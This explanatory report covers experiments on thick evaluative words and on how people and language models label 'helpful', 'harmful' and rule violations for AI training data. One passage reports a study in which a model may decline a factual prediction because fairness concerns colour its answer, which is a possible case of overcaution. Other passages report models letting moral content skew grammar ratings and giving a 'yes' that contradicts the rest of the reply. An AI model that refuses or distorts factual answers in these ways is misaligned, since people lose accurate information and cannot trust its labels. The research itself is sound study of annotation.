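| A hint that depends on context | 2.70 |

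The thick words should have been rated like the entailments if the evaluation were part of their meaning, or like the hints if it were only a hint. Their ratings matched neither, but they were within about 0.7 points of the entailments and more than 3.5 points above the hints. Willemsen and Reuter concluded that their data favour the view that the evaluation is part of the meaning. The ratings of the negative words did not differ significantly from those of the entailments. In every pair the negative word scored higher than its opposite, a gap Willemsen and Reuter call the polarity effect. For behaviour, ratings ranged from 5.12 for "honest" to 8.05 for "cruel".

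Small differences on this scale probably mean little. Participants gave 6.10 to the "lake" sentence, in which a speaker calls something a lake but denies saying that it consists of water, and 6.60 to the sentence about "compassionate" behaviour. This gap is not a good reason to think that goodness is tied more closely to compassion than water is to lakes, and some participants may have been thinking of dried-up lakes.

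The choice of words also limits the result. Willemsen and Reuter left out terms whose values many people reject, including terms about religion and sexual morals. That excludes words like "chaste" and "lewd", from which Väyrynen drew much of his evidence.

### Why praise may be easier to take back

The 2020 paper tested three explanations of the polarity effect. One was that the negative words were stronger, but when 399 people rated the words for strength, the positive ones scored higher. Another was that people can easily imagine someone being too honest, but not someone being so rude that it becomes a good thing. To test this, the researchers asked 212 people how natural it sounds to call an act "courageous, but good" or "rude, but bad". "But" signals a contrast, so such sentences should sound odd if the word already contains the evaluation. Both kinds sounded odd, but the positive ones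 less so (3.81 against 2.71 out of 9).

Willemsen and Reuter took this as evidence against the second explanation, because the sentences gave participants little reason to look for exceptions. This seems hasty, since "courageous, but good" makes most sense to someone who has thought of a courageous act that wasn't good. They took the explanation more seriously in the 2021 study, where participants spent slightly longer on the positive words, as they would if they were searching for exceptions. But the gap also appeared for character, where exceptions are harder to find, which counts against the explanation.

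The 2020 paper favoured a third explanation, that social norms are stricter about negative words. Calling someone "cruel" without meaning it can damage their reputation, while carelessly calling them "kind" does little harm. 190 people rated whether Sally should have avoided a word if she didn't mean its evaluation, and they agreed more strongly for negative words (6.9) than for positive ones (5.8). But people would also answer this way if disapproval were part of what "cruel" means, so the result doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

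Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) later proposed, in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, that positive words have two uses. In one, which they call deflated, the word says only that someone met the minimum of decency people expect from one another. For example, a customer may call a shop assistant honest for giving the right change and mean that she did what anyone should. Negative words have no deflated use, because people don't expect one another to be even slightly cruel.

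They tested this on 700 people with a stricter sentence, in which the speaker denied saying anything positive or negative and added that she meant the word neutrally. Positive thick words averaged 4.90, but few ratings were near the middle and most clustered at 1 and 9. The researchers infer that people recognise two uses of these words. However, each participant judged only one sentence, so the two peaks might instead come from two groups of people, one of which never accepts a neutral use of "honest". The researchers' third experiment is better evidence for the proposal because it varied the behaviour being described. When somebody merely did what was expected, participants took a positive word as less positive and as giving little or no praise.

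Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022), in *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, found that the polarity effect occurs with "good" and "bad" too, not just with thick words. If any word has an evaluation as part of its meaning, "good" does. So if people can take back a word's positive evaluation more easily than a negative one, that is weak evidence that the positive evaluation lies outside the word's meaning.

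The effect's generality is also in doubt. *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026) found no reliable difference between positive and negative thick terms, or between moral, epistemic and aesthetic ones, and concluded that thick terms form a homogeneous class. The studies that found the effect come from one group of collaborators and mostly use the same kind of sentence, so an outside result against it deserves some weight.

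### What this might mean for "helpful" and "harmful"

None of the Zurich experiments described here tested "helpful" or "harmful", so applying their results to these words is an inference. If "helpful" works like "friendly", some annotators will apply it to any chatbot answer that does its job, while others will reserve it for answers they would praise. Two annotators could then agree about the quality of an answer and still label it differently.

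If "harmful" works like "cruel", annotators will take it as an accusation even when they are told to use it neutrally. Telling them that the label implies no criticism means asking them to accept much the same statement that participants found contradictory when Sally made it. An annotator who thinks the five-day fasting plan will injure some users, but that adults are entitled to have it, may therefore leave the label off. It would then look in the dataset as if she thought the plan was safe.

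"Harmful" is probably less accusatory than "cruel", though. A doctor can call chemotherapy harmful to healthy cells without criticising anybody, so the effect could be weak or absent for this word. Researchers could check this cheaply by running the same test on the four annotation words.

An annotator can mean "harmful" as a criticism without thinking that the chatbot should have refused. Willemsen and Martens, in *Does Evaluative Language Provide Reasons to Act?*, tested Williams's idea that thick concepts guide action. In their first study, participants imagined Sally listing the pros and cons of an option. If she wrote that the option would be cruel, they expected her to count that against it. But when a speaker called Robin's act cruel and denied saying that Robin should have acted differently, participants saw little contradiction. Across 601 people, contradiction ratings for such denials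 averaged 3.80 for evaluative words, compared with 8.01 for denying an entailment and 3.66 for denying a hint. If this carries over to "harmful", developers can't infer a refusal policy directly from the label.

### Ratings and the question of separability

The cancellability test measures what listeners think a speaker has committed herself to. A high rating does not settle whether the concept is separable. For example, a speaker cannot call someone a bachelor and then deny that he is unmarried without contradiction, yet the concept can be separated into "unmarried" and "man". The ratings for "cruel" are therefore compatible with both Kirchin's view that description and evaluation are fused and Elstein and Hurka's view that they are two parts of one meaning.

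The ratings are also compatible with some views that put the evaluation outside the word's meaning. Willemsen and Reuter point out that listeners resist the denial of background assumptions too. Low ratings would have been more informative because, they think, such ratings would have counted against Kirchin's view and Elstein and Hurka's, which both place the evaluation in the word's meaning.

The philosopher Bianca Cepollaro, who later worked with the group, made a related point in a commentary on Willemsen in *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy*. Those who think the evaluation is part of a word's meaning can say that charitable listeners look for a non-literal reading when a sentence would otherwise be absurd, which lowers the ratings a little. Those who think the word only hints at the evaluation can reply that the hint accompanies the word so regularly that people struggle to ignore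 it, which raises the ratings. She adds that each side must then test the extra mechanism it proposes.

McDowell's argument is even less closely related to these experiments. It concerns an outsider who has to pick out new cases of a virtue without understanding why anyone values it. The participants already understood "rude", and the researchers did not ask them to find new examples of it.

### Finding evaluative adjectives in large collections of text

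Researchers must choose the words for an experiment in advance, and philosophers have mostly done so by intuition. Software that scores words as positive or negative can't pick out the evaluative ones, because many words have pleasant or unpleasant associations without evaluating anything. In one widely used dictionary of such scores, "sunny" has the same score as "honest" (+0.76), although calling a day sunny doesn't express approval of anyone's conduct. "Moldy" and "rude" also share a score (−0.71).

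Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023), in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, looked at how often people put "truly" or "really" in front of an adjective. They suspected that these words stress an evaluation, so "truly honest" should be more common than "truly sunny". They chose 45 adjectives: thin ones, thick ones, descriptive ones such as "wooden", and what they call value-associated ones, such as "sunny" and "homeless". They counted uses in the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a large collection of texts.

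Each adjective's score is the average of two ratios:

score(x) = ½ × [ T(x) / average T + R(x) / average R ]

T(x) is the share of uses of x that follow "truly", and R(x) is the share that follow "really". Dividing each share by its average over all 45 adjectives keeps "really", which is much more common than "truly", from dominating the score. Out of every thousand uses of "courageous", 2.74 follow "truly" and 4.22 follow "really". The averages are about 0.84 and 5.6 per thousand, so "courageous" scores ½ × (3.28 + 0.75), or about 2.02.

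Thin adjectives scored 2.31 on average, thick non-moral ones such as "boring" 1.75, and thick moral ones 0.99. Value-associated adjectives scored 0.25 and descriptive ones 0.22. The researchers also counted "very" as a control. It did not separate the groups, since people say "very narrow" about as readily as "very rude".

A statistical model using only this score correctly sorted 39 of 43 adjectives into evaluative and non-evaluative, after the researchers set aside two with extreme scores. Always guessing the larger group would have sorted 24 correctly. The model seems to have been tested on the same words it was fitted to, which would overstate its accuracy on new words. The result also measures agreement with the researchers' own sorting, which rested partly on intuition.

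The four mistakes were "cruel", "friendly", "rich" and "loud". In the 2021 experiment, "cruel" was the thick word whose evaluation people found hardest to take back, yet its corpus score is level with that of "rich". "Courageous" has the highest score of any moral thick word, although its evaluation is among the easiest to take back. So how often people emphasise an evaluation seems to be a poor guide to how firmly it is attached to the word. The model also gave "lewd", a standard example of a thick concept, only an 8 percent chance of being evaluative.

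A score of this kind averages over thousands of uses, but an annotator has to interpret one sentence at a time. In *Why are reckless socks not (more of) a thing?*, Baumgartner (2022) analyzed individual sentences. He took about 18,000 usable sentences from Reddit in which "and" joins two adjectives, as in "honest and sensitive", and predicted whether one adjective was evaluative, mainly from how positive or negative the other was. His best model was right about 62 percent of the time, compared with about 57 percent for always guessing the more common class. Adjectives applied to people and other living things were more likely to be evaluative than those applied to objects.

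### Judging whether a side effect was intentional

The words discussed so far are openly evaluative, but Joshua Knobe's *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003) concerns a question that looks purely factual, whether someone did something intentionally. In Knobe's story, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants as much profit as possible. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 82 percent said yes. Others heard the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23 percent said he helped the environment intentionally.

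The chairman knows and wants the same things in both versions. Only the moral character of the side effect differs, and this seems to change people's answers about his state of mind. Knobe found the same pattern with a lieutenant who doesn't care whether his orders move soldiers into or out of the line of fire. The result, usually called the Knobe effect or side-effect effect, has replicated well. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that repeated 28 psychological experiments in many countries, tested the chairman story on several thousand people and found a gap at least as large as the original.

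Researchers agree much less about the explanation. Knobe came to think that moral considerations help determine when the concept of intentional action applies, and that participants are therefore using it correctly. Others think that people want to blame the chairman and use the word too broadly to do so. Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that participants avoid saying that he did not harm the environment intentionally because it would sound like excusing him.

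Richard Holton proposed that the asymmetry arises because knowingly breaking a norm counts as breaking it intentionally, while merely happening to conform to a norm doesn't count as conforming intentionally. This fits well with another of Knobe's stories, in which an executive in Nazi Germany makes a change for profit, knowing that it will violate a racial law. Most people say he violated the law intentionally. When the change happens to comply with the law instead, far fewer say he fulfilled it intentionally. Participants presumably approve of breaking such a law, so a wish to blame him can't easily explain their answers.

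Edouard Machery argued that morality is not essential to this difference in what people call intentional. When a customer accepts an extra charge to get the drink he wants, people say he paid it intentionally, but they are less willing to say he intentionally got a free cup that comes with the drink. Machery proposed that people regard costs that someone accepts for the sake of a goal as intentional. This explanation works less well for the chairman, who doesn't regard harm to the environment as a cost, unless participants count it as one even though he doesn't.

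These explanations disagree about whether the participants are making a mistake, but on all of them the answer to "Did he do it intentionally?" can depend on more than what he knew and wanted. The contradiction ratings may have the same weakness. Willemsen and Reuter mention Knobe's finding when they discuss the polarity effect, because participants who disapprove of someone backing out of an insult may express their disapproval by calling her inconsistent. "Does Sally contradict herself?" would then also be a question that looks factual but whose answers are influenced by an evaluation.

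Annotators who mark whether a writer intentionally deceived readers are in a similar position. Two of them may agree on everything the writer knew and wanted, yet answer differently because only one thinks the result was bad. Clearer instructions might help if blame distorts their answers, but if Knobe is right about the concept, no instruction could remove the evaluation without changing the question. A project could ask only what the writer knew, but James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter (2010) found a similar asymmetry in judgments about knowledge. People were more willing to say that the chairman knew his programme would harm the environment than that he knew it would help.

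## Controlled experiments that ask annotators factual and evaluative questions

Knobe gave each participant one invented story. Annotation teams have thousands of real items, so they can look for a similar effect by asking one group of annotators a factual question about each item and another group an evaluative one. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, did this with photographs and online comments to find out whether engineers can collect feature labels, which record whether a stated feature is present, and infer verdict labels from them. For example, if a forum bans obscene language, engineers might train a classifier to recognise obscene language and treat whatever it finds as a violation. The researchers suspect that this is standard practice, although few developers disclose enough about their labelling for anyone to check.

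### One rule, two questions

The researchers wrote four short codes based on real ones. Each code lists three features, and an item breaks the code if it has any of them.

| Code | Features that break it |
|---|---|
| Clothes at an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
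| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, gender, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

The researchers left out features that would require annotators to guess someone's state of mind or have specialist knowledge, so the dress code doesn't mention "sexually provocative" clothes.

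For each code, the researchers picked 2,000 items in which at least one feature was arguably present, and had 20 annotators label each item in each condition. In all, 3,373 people took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Annotators in the feature condition saw a photograph or comment and marked whether each of the three features was present, without knowing that a rule existed. The researchers then applied the rule, counting an answer as "violation" if the annotator had marked at least one feature. Annotators in the verdict condition read the code, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Nobody worked in both conditions for the same code.

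Suppose 14 of the 20 feature annotators think a plate of fish and chips contains a significant amount of fried food, and nobody marks any other feature. The researchers then score the meal as 70 percent "violation". Since the code consists only of the three features, about 70 percent of the verdict annotators should also find that the meal breaks it.

The annotators who judged the rule directly found fewer violations under all four codes. The gap averaged between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothes and comments. These annotators were also less likely to mark 11 of the 12 individual features as present.

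The researchers then tested each item separately. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 37.8 percent of the meals, and for 63 percent of the meals on which the feature annotators had disagreed most with each other. They differed significantly for only 3.5 percent of the comments. A test with the usual 5 percent cut-off can flag up to 5 percent of items when there is no real difference, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the question changed the label of any particular comment. This is unfortunate because comments are the closest of the four kinds of item to the text that AI developers label.

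### Checks on the gap, and its cost to a classifier

The verdicts may have differed from the feature labels only because the code gave the verdict annotators more information, such as that the outfit was for an office. To check this, a third group marked the same features after learning what they were for, such as deciding whether meals were "healthy and wholesome" or comments "respectful". Their labels still differed significantly from the verdicts on average. For meals and dogs, the extra information made no significant difference to the feature labels. For comments, it made the mismatch worse, raising the share of items with significantly different labels from about 4 to 10 percent.

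The researchers ran further checks on part of the data. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated it, made no significant difference, so the gap doesn't come from reluctance to use the word "violation". It also didn't matter whether annotators gave their verdict before or after marking the features. There was some reason to expect an order effect, because an older study the researchers cite, by Rita Simon and Linda Mahan, found that jurors were less likely to convict if they had first estimated how probable it was that the defendant did it.

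Next, the researchers trained one set of classifiers on the feature labels and another on the verdict labels, and tested both against the verdicts on unseen items. The classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. The average loss was as large as the loss from adding 20 to 40 percent noise to the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the training data. For comments, switching to verdict labels improved accuracy by 5.54 percent, while switching to a larger language model improved it by 2.12 percent. However, the results for comments varied a lot, and the gain was not significant on every test.

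"Accuracy" here means agreement with the verdict annotators. Balagopalan and colleagues choose this standard because automated systems are supposed to make the judgments people would make. But a landlord who wants every large dog kept out, as his code states, might think the classifier trained on feature labels is better and the verdict annotators are too lenient.

### Does the gap show that judgment cannot be decomposed?

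Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that people judge violations in a "holistic process" that does not split neatly into finding the facts and then applying the rule. If this is right, feature labels cannot replace verdicts, as McDowell's argument predicts. But the experiment is an odd test of McDowell, who was concerned with words like "cruel", for which he thought nobody could supply a matching neutral description. Here the researchers supplied the description themselves, and a dog breaks the pet code if and only if it is large, unkempt or aggressive-looking. They found that annotators called fewer dogs "large" when a rule depended on it. This is closer to Knobe's finding about "intentionally" than to McDowell's claim about thick concepts.

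The researchers also suggest an explanation that does not need holism. Annotators asked for verdicts seem to give items the benefit of the doubt, perhaps because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, might harm someone. An annotator who thinks a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation should answer "yes" only when she is more than 75 percent sure. On this reading, judgment separates fairly well into an estimate of the facts and a view of how bad each kind of mistake would be. A team could keep its feature labels and require more annotators to mark a feature before it counts as a violation.

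This remedy would work only if the two questions put the items in roughly the same order, from clear violations to clearly innocent items. Some evidence suggests that they do. For meals and dogs, the average gap, ignoring direction, was about 20 points, and the average drop was 15 to 20 points. Most of the movement was therefore in one direction, as we would expect from a stricter cut-off. A proper test would fit a stricter cut-off on half of the items and measure how well it predicts the verdicts on the other half.

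However, the gap was widest for plates of food and dogs, which doesn't fit well with the idea that annotators are lenient because they don't want to hurt anyone. If that were the reason, the gap should be widest for clothes and comments, where annotators are accusing a person of breaking a rule. Banning a dog may force its owner to move, but it seems unlikely that annotators worried more about school caterers than about women whose skirts they judged too short.

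Meals and dogs also both have vague features. "High", "significant", "large" and "well groomed" all require a comparison with something, while a T-shirt either has writing on it or doesn't. This suggests that many of the features were never purely factual. The researchers accept that the features are often subjective, but reply that subjectivity alone would produce the same proportion of "yes" answers in both conditions. That is true if each annotator's idea of "large" stays fixed, but not necessarily if it depends on what the answer is for. An annotator describing photographs would call a Labrador large, but might not when deciding whether to turn it away from a flat.

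The added-context condition counts against this reading, because annotators who knew that the question was about small indoor spaces still labelled dogs much as before. But knowing what a feature is relevant to is different from knowing that a dog will be excluded because of it. If vagueness is the right explanation, the experiment compared two questions that both required a standard of acceptability, so it cannot show whether a plainly factual question could replace a verdict. Researchers could test this by printing each dog's weight under its photograph and banning dogs over 20 kilograms. A gap that remained even then would be much better evidence for holism. The original researchers list the effect of subjective features as a question for future work.

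The if-then rule may also produce part of the gap arithmetically. If annotators wrongly mark an absent feature 10 percent of the time, an item with none of the three features has about a 27 percent chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting at least one wrong mark, and one mark is enough for a violation. A single verdict question leaves only one chance for error. The gap also appeared on 11 of the 12 separate features, which suggests that the rule doesn't explain the whole gap. However, most verdict annotators marked the features after giving their verdict, and someone who has just decided that a meal is acceptable has a reason not to mark it as high in sugar.

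The experiment gives good evidence that annotators apply the same descriptive words less often when a rule depends on them, but weak evidence that description and evaluation are inseparable. Whether or not they can be separated, a project that needs verdicts should at least test its classifier on some verdict labels, as Balagopalan and colleagues recommend.

Another response is to be stricter about what counts as a fact. *NoRA* (2026), a benchmark about what a person should do next in scenes filmed from that person's point of view, has annotators list five to ten facts about each scene before they consider reasons for acting. Its instructions tell them to avoid "thick" labels such as "rude" or "irresponsible" "when the same information could be stated as observable scene evidence". Hare would say that the information can always be stated this way, but McDowell would say that for some labels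 it can never be fully stated this way. The instruction does not cover those labels.

### Agreement under detailed guidelines

The codes in these experiments did not define "large" or "obscene", so the annotators had to decide what the words meant. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of giving annotators more guidance on what a term means. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition of hate speech.

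| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The first column of figures is the share of cases in which two annotators gave a post the same label. It makes the first group look more united than it was, because people who give most posts the same label will often agree by luck. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

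κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, found by squaring each label's overall share and adding the results. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement in the first group, worked out backwards from the published figures, was about 67 percent, roughly what you get when four-fifths of all the labels are the same. Kappa is therefore (0.739 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674), or 0.20, which means the annotators achieved a fifth of the agreement possible beyond chance.

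As with the three-day limit on fasting plans, the second group's 0.78 shows only that annotators can apply a written standard, not that the standard is right or that detailed guidelines had turned hatefulness into a factual question. If one platform's guidelines protected politicians from insults about their religion and another's did not, annotators at each platform could reach a kappa of 0.78 while the two groups gave the same joke about a senator's religion opposite labels.

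Röttger and colleagues think that there is no single objective truth about what is hateful, and that dataset creators should choose between two aims. One is to survey annotators' own beliefs (their "descriptive paradigm", called opinion-surveying annotation in this report). The other is to have annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines (their "prescriptive paradigm", called guideline-applying annotation in this report).

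Whether annotators are giving opinions or applying guidelines determines how a team should treat disagreement. In an opinion survey, the split is the finding, which is why Coyne would keep the percentages. Kappa then measures at best how subjective the task is, and a low value doesn't mean the annotators did poorly. When annotators apply guidelines, a split means that somebody misread the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. A majority vote makes sense here because there is a correct answer, which is whatever the guidelines imply for the post. So epistemic aggregation can suit an evaluative word once somebody has fixed a standard for it, but it establishes only what that standard implies.

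The third group's result is probably the most useful for people who build datasets. Its annotators had the official-sounding question and a definition, yet they agreed with each other no more than people who were reporting their feelings did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided their annotators. A team that writes a one-paragraph definition and takes a majority vote may think it is applying a standard when it is polling the opinions of a small, unrepresentative group.

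Surveying annotators' opinions and getting them to follow guidelines are both hard. A proper survey takes dozens or hundreds of annotators per item, and Röttger and colleagues mention a project that collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. Guidelines always have gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgment. The experiment used 200 posts from a single collection, so it doesn't show how well the guidelines would work on kinds of posts their writers hadn't anticipated, where McDowell would expect them to fail.

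### Two meanings of "descriptive"

The two papers use "descriptive" to mean different things. For Balagopalan and colleagues, a descriptive question asks whether a feature is present, as opposed to whether a rule has been broken. For Röttger and colleagues, a descriptive project records what annotators believe, as opposed to having them apply someone else's belief. A question can be descriptive in one sense and not in the other, as these examples about an online comment show.

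| | Annotator's own standard | Written standard |
|---|---|---|
| Feature label | "Is the language in this comment obscene?" | "Does this comment contain a word from the attached list?" |
| Verdict label | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | "Does this comment break section 4 of the guidelines?" |

Balagopalan and colleagues write that both of Röttger's paradigms are "descriptive" in their sense, since neither asks annotators to judge whether a post violates a policy. This is only half convincing, because asking "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" is very like asking whether the post breaks a rule against hate speech. The main difference is that the answer has no consequences. That matters a good deal if annotators are lenient because a verdict has consequences, but otherwise it is hard to see why it should. Neither experiment tested whether the gap between feature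 labels and verdict labels would persist under guidelines as detailed as those that Röttger's second group received.

### Language models asked what is likely and what should happen

Researchers now also use language models as annotators, and can ask them the same pairs of questions. According to an early study, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024), models' answers shift away from what is statistically likely and towards an ideal. If so, a model asked for a plain description may give one that is partly a recommendation.

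*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 697 scenarios in which two candidates have identical qualifications but belong to different social groups. In one scenario, two people who differ only in race compete for an interview for a field service technician job. When asked who is likely to be picked, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted the candidate from the privileged group and cited documented discrimination. When asked who should be picked and told to choose one, it chose the other candidate. GPT-5.5 treated the candidates as equal both times.

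The researchers' score is the share of "should" questions on which a model treats the candidates equally, minus the same share for "likely" questions. A model scores 1 if it always treats the candidates equally on "should" questions and never does on "likely" questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.52. GPT-5.5 averaged −0.14, or 0.02 when the researchers removed the instruction to choose one candidate.

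A low score does not necessarily indicate a mistake. A model may refuse to predict who will get the job because fairness considerations are affecting its factual answer, or because it is sensibly cautious about predicting from so little information, and the score does not distinguish between these reasons. The score also counts equal treatment as the correct answer to the "should" question, and the researchers acknowledge that supporters of affirmative action dispute this.

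The scores also depend heavily on wording. Removing a single cue such as "should" or "likely" from a simplified prompt shifted a model's average by up to 0.46 and changed the ranking of the models, though it never turned a positive average into a negative one. When choosing between identical candidates, all six models favoured the one listed first. Anyone using a model to compare two chatbot answers should therefore run each comparison in both orders.

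These scenarios are an easy test of separation because the factual and evaluative questions are worded separately, not combined in one word such as "misleading". A model that does badly on them is unlikely to give trustworthy feature labels on harder material, but doing well shows little about how it handles thick concepts.

A model's "yes" can be hard to interpret. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, collected 1.1 million replies from eight models, in six languages, to stories about acts that might be wrong. After a plain question such as "Was what Finn did wrong?", the opening "yes" or "no" conflicted with the rest of the sentence in 3.3 percent of replies. After "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", it conflicted in 31.3 percent. The sentences themselves hardly changed, so the models' judgments seem to have been stable while the meaning of "yes" varied. On plain questions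 the models also leaned towards "no", whichever way round the question was put. Software that records only the first word would record these habits as verdicts. Balagopalan and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in people by asking about compliance as well as violation.

### A rule's wording and its purpose

Feature labels capture whether an item matches the words of a rule, but people who apply rules also consider their purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, compared people and models on stories in which a rule's wording and purpose conflict. In one, a restaurant has a sign forbidding dogs because unruly pets disturb the customers. Louis brings a well-behaved service dog, which violates the rule's wording but not its purpose. Paula brings a squawking parrot, which violates its purpose but not its wording. Participants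 rated on a seven-point scale whether each of them broke the rule.

In the first experiment, both wording and purpose affected the ratings of the 115 people and all four models. Half of the stories were new, written after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. People gave the wording slightly less weight in the new stories than in the old ones, which the researchers had not expected, and the models' answers shifted in the same direction. A second experiment with four newer, smaller models varied the instructions and reversed the scale. The models' average ratings still correlated with the human ones, at a median of about 0.91.

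This suggests another reason why feature labels and verdicts differ. Everyone would mark "dog" as present when Louis walks in, but many would still hesitate to say that he broke the rule. The threshold for "dog" can't explain their hesitation, because nobody doubts that the animal is a dog. To predict the verdict, a team would also need a label for whether the case defeats the purpose of the rule. An annotator could supply that label without approving of the rule, as with Nagel's characterizing judgments. Attention to purpose explains the results of Balagopalan and colleagues less well, because it should sometimes add violations, as it does with Paula's parrot, but their verdict annotators almost always found fewer.

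Repeated answers from the same model varied less than answers from different people, even though the researchers had adjusted each model's randomness to match human variation as closely as possible. In the first experiment, the average standard deviation was 1.16 for people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the models, although the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four models. Running a model 240 times is therefore a poor substitute for asking 240 people. On an evaluative question, the runs miss much of the range of human opinion. If the question is factual, they probably share the same mistakes, so a majority vote is not much more reliable than a single run.

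*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a related worry about courts. Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The paper objects that this assumes there is one correct answer and that a capable model can supply it. Competent speakers may disagree about whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" under a ban on vehicles in a park, for example, and a single confident reply hides that disagreement.

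### Recognising evaluation, and confusing kinds of value

Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, asked 24 linguistics students to decide whether sentences in TED talk transcripts were factual or evaluative. Two students labelled each talk. Their agreement was moderate for talks on education, entertainment, politics and technology, with kappas of at least 0.51, and much lower for history and psychology. They agreed less still about whether an evaluation expressed an emotion, judged a person or assessed a thing.

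One student and the senior linguist on the team thought "We have knowledge" was evaluative in its context, while the other student thought it was a plain statement of fact. The researchers attributed this to the second student's tiredness or lack of concentration. That seems unfair, since they themselves say the sentence looks purely factual, and their guidelines did not specify whether annotators should look for explicit or implicit evaluation. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, the researchers wanted guideline-applying annotation, but their guidelines left this choice to the annotators.

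The researchers then tested language models. A Qwen model reached an F1 score of 0.79 against the senior linguist's labels when deciding whether a sentence was evaluative. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that really are evaluative with the share of evaluative sentences that the model flags, and a perfect score is 1. A model fine-tuned to sort evaluations into kinds reached 0.77. The researchers conclude that models can help with complex annotation. But the standard was one expert's judgment of 440 sentences, so the scores measure how well the models imitate her. If the students who disagreed with her were sometimes right, the models have also learned her mistakes.

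Some models mix up different kinds of value. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made versions of each with more and more grammatical mistakes. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost uncorrelated (0.05). For the small model Qwen2.5 7B the correlation was 0.46, because its grammar ratings fell when the act was immoral. It gave −3.77 out of 10 for grammar to the flawless sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult". Morality affected grammar ratings mostly in openly available models. The researchers also asked models to rate the economic value of sentences that mentioned a cheap or expensive object in the background. Some commercial models, including GPT-5.4 nano, gave higher ratings when the act was more moral.

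"Value entanglement" is easily confused with the philosophers' entanglement, which is a claim about concepts. Putnam and McDowell think that even a speaker who fully understands "cruel" can't completely separate its factual and evaluative sides. The concept of grammar, however, has nothing to do with the treatment of children, and the human raters kept the two apart without difficulty. The models were making a mistake, which the researchers could correct by suppressing the internal activity associated with morality. If McDowell is right, no comparable operation would improve someone's grasp of "cruel". The mistake still matters for annotation, because rubrics score an answer separately for accuracy, clarity and harmlessness, and each score needs to measure the quality it names. If a model marked down an answer's clarity because its content was unpleasant, the three qualities would look more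 closely related than they are.

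## How "helpful" and "harmful" were labelled in AI training data

Balagopalan and colleagues wrote their own codes, so they knew which features broke each rule. Companies that train chatbots have usually had no such code. They paid people, gave them longer or shorter explanations of "helpful" and "harmful", asked them to choose the more helpful or more harmful of two answers, and trained reward models on the choices.

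### Anthropic leaves the words to its workers

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), at the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* to call an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They described a helpful assistant as one that attempts the task, asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests, for example by suggesting an easier method to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language. It only has to attempt the task "as long as this isn't harmful", so an annotator needs a view about harm before she can apply "helpful". A harmless assistant, in their description, avoids giving offence, refuses to help with dangerous acts and takes care with consequential advice. They added that what people consider harmful varies between cultures and with who is using the assistant, when and where. They thought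 honesty was the most objective of the three, since it includes getting facts right.

In an appendix, they considered whether "helpful" and "harmless" are really one criterion. If it is never in anyone's interest to be harmed, and withholding something that is in people's interest always harms them, then a perfectly harmless assistant is also perfectly helpful. The researchers kept two words because in practice people find it easier to tell an active harm from a withheld benefit. They left open whether an assistant should serve what people want, what they would want on reflection or what is good for them. They also left open whose interests count and how to combine those interests.

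In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers compare chatbot replies. They wanted to test training methods rather than define "helpful" and "harmful", so they mostly let workers interpret the words "as they see fit". In one task, workers asked a chatbot for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke the chatbot into behaving badly and chose the more harmful reply. The first batch of data contained about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm.

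The researchers hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lack of checking. Pooling judgments suits questions with a correct answer better than it suits an invitation to use one's own idea of harm. The crowd was also small, and when the researchers reviewed their workforce, about 20 people had produced some 80 percent of the data. Each comparison normally came from the one person having the conversation, so there was no vote on individual items. Fitting the reward model to all the comparisons was the only step that combined the workers' views.

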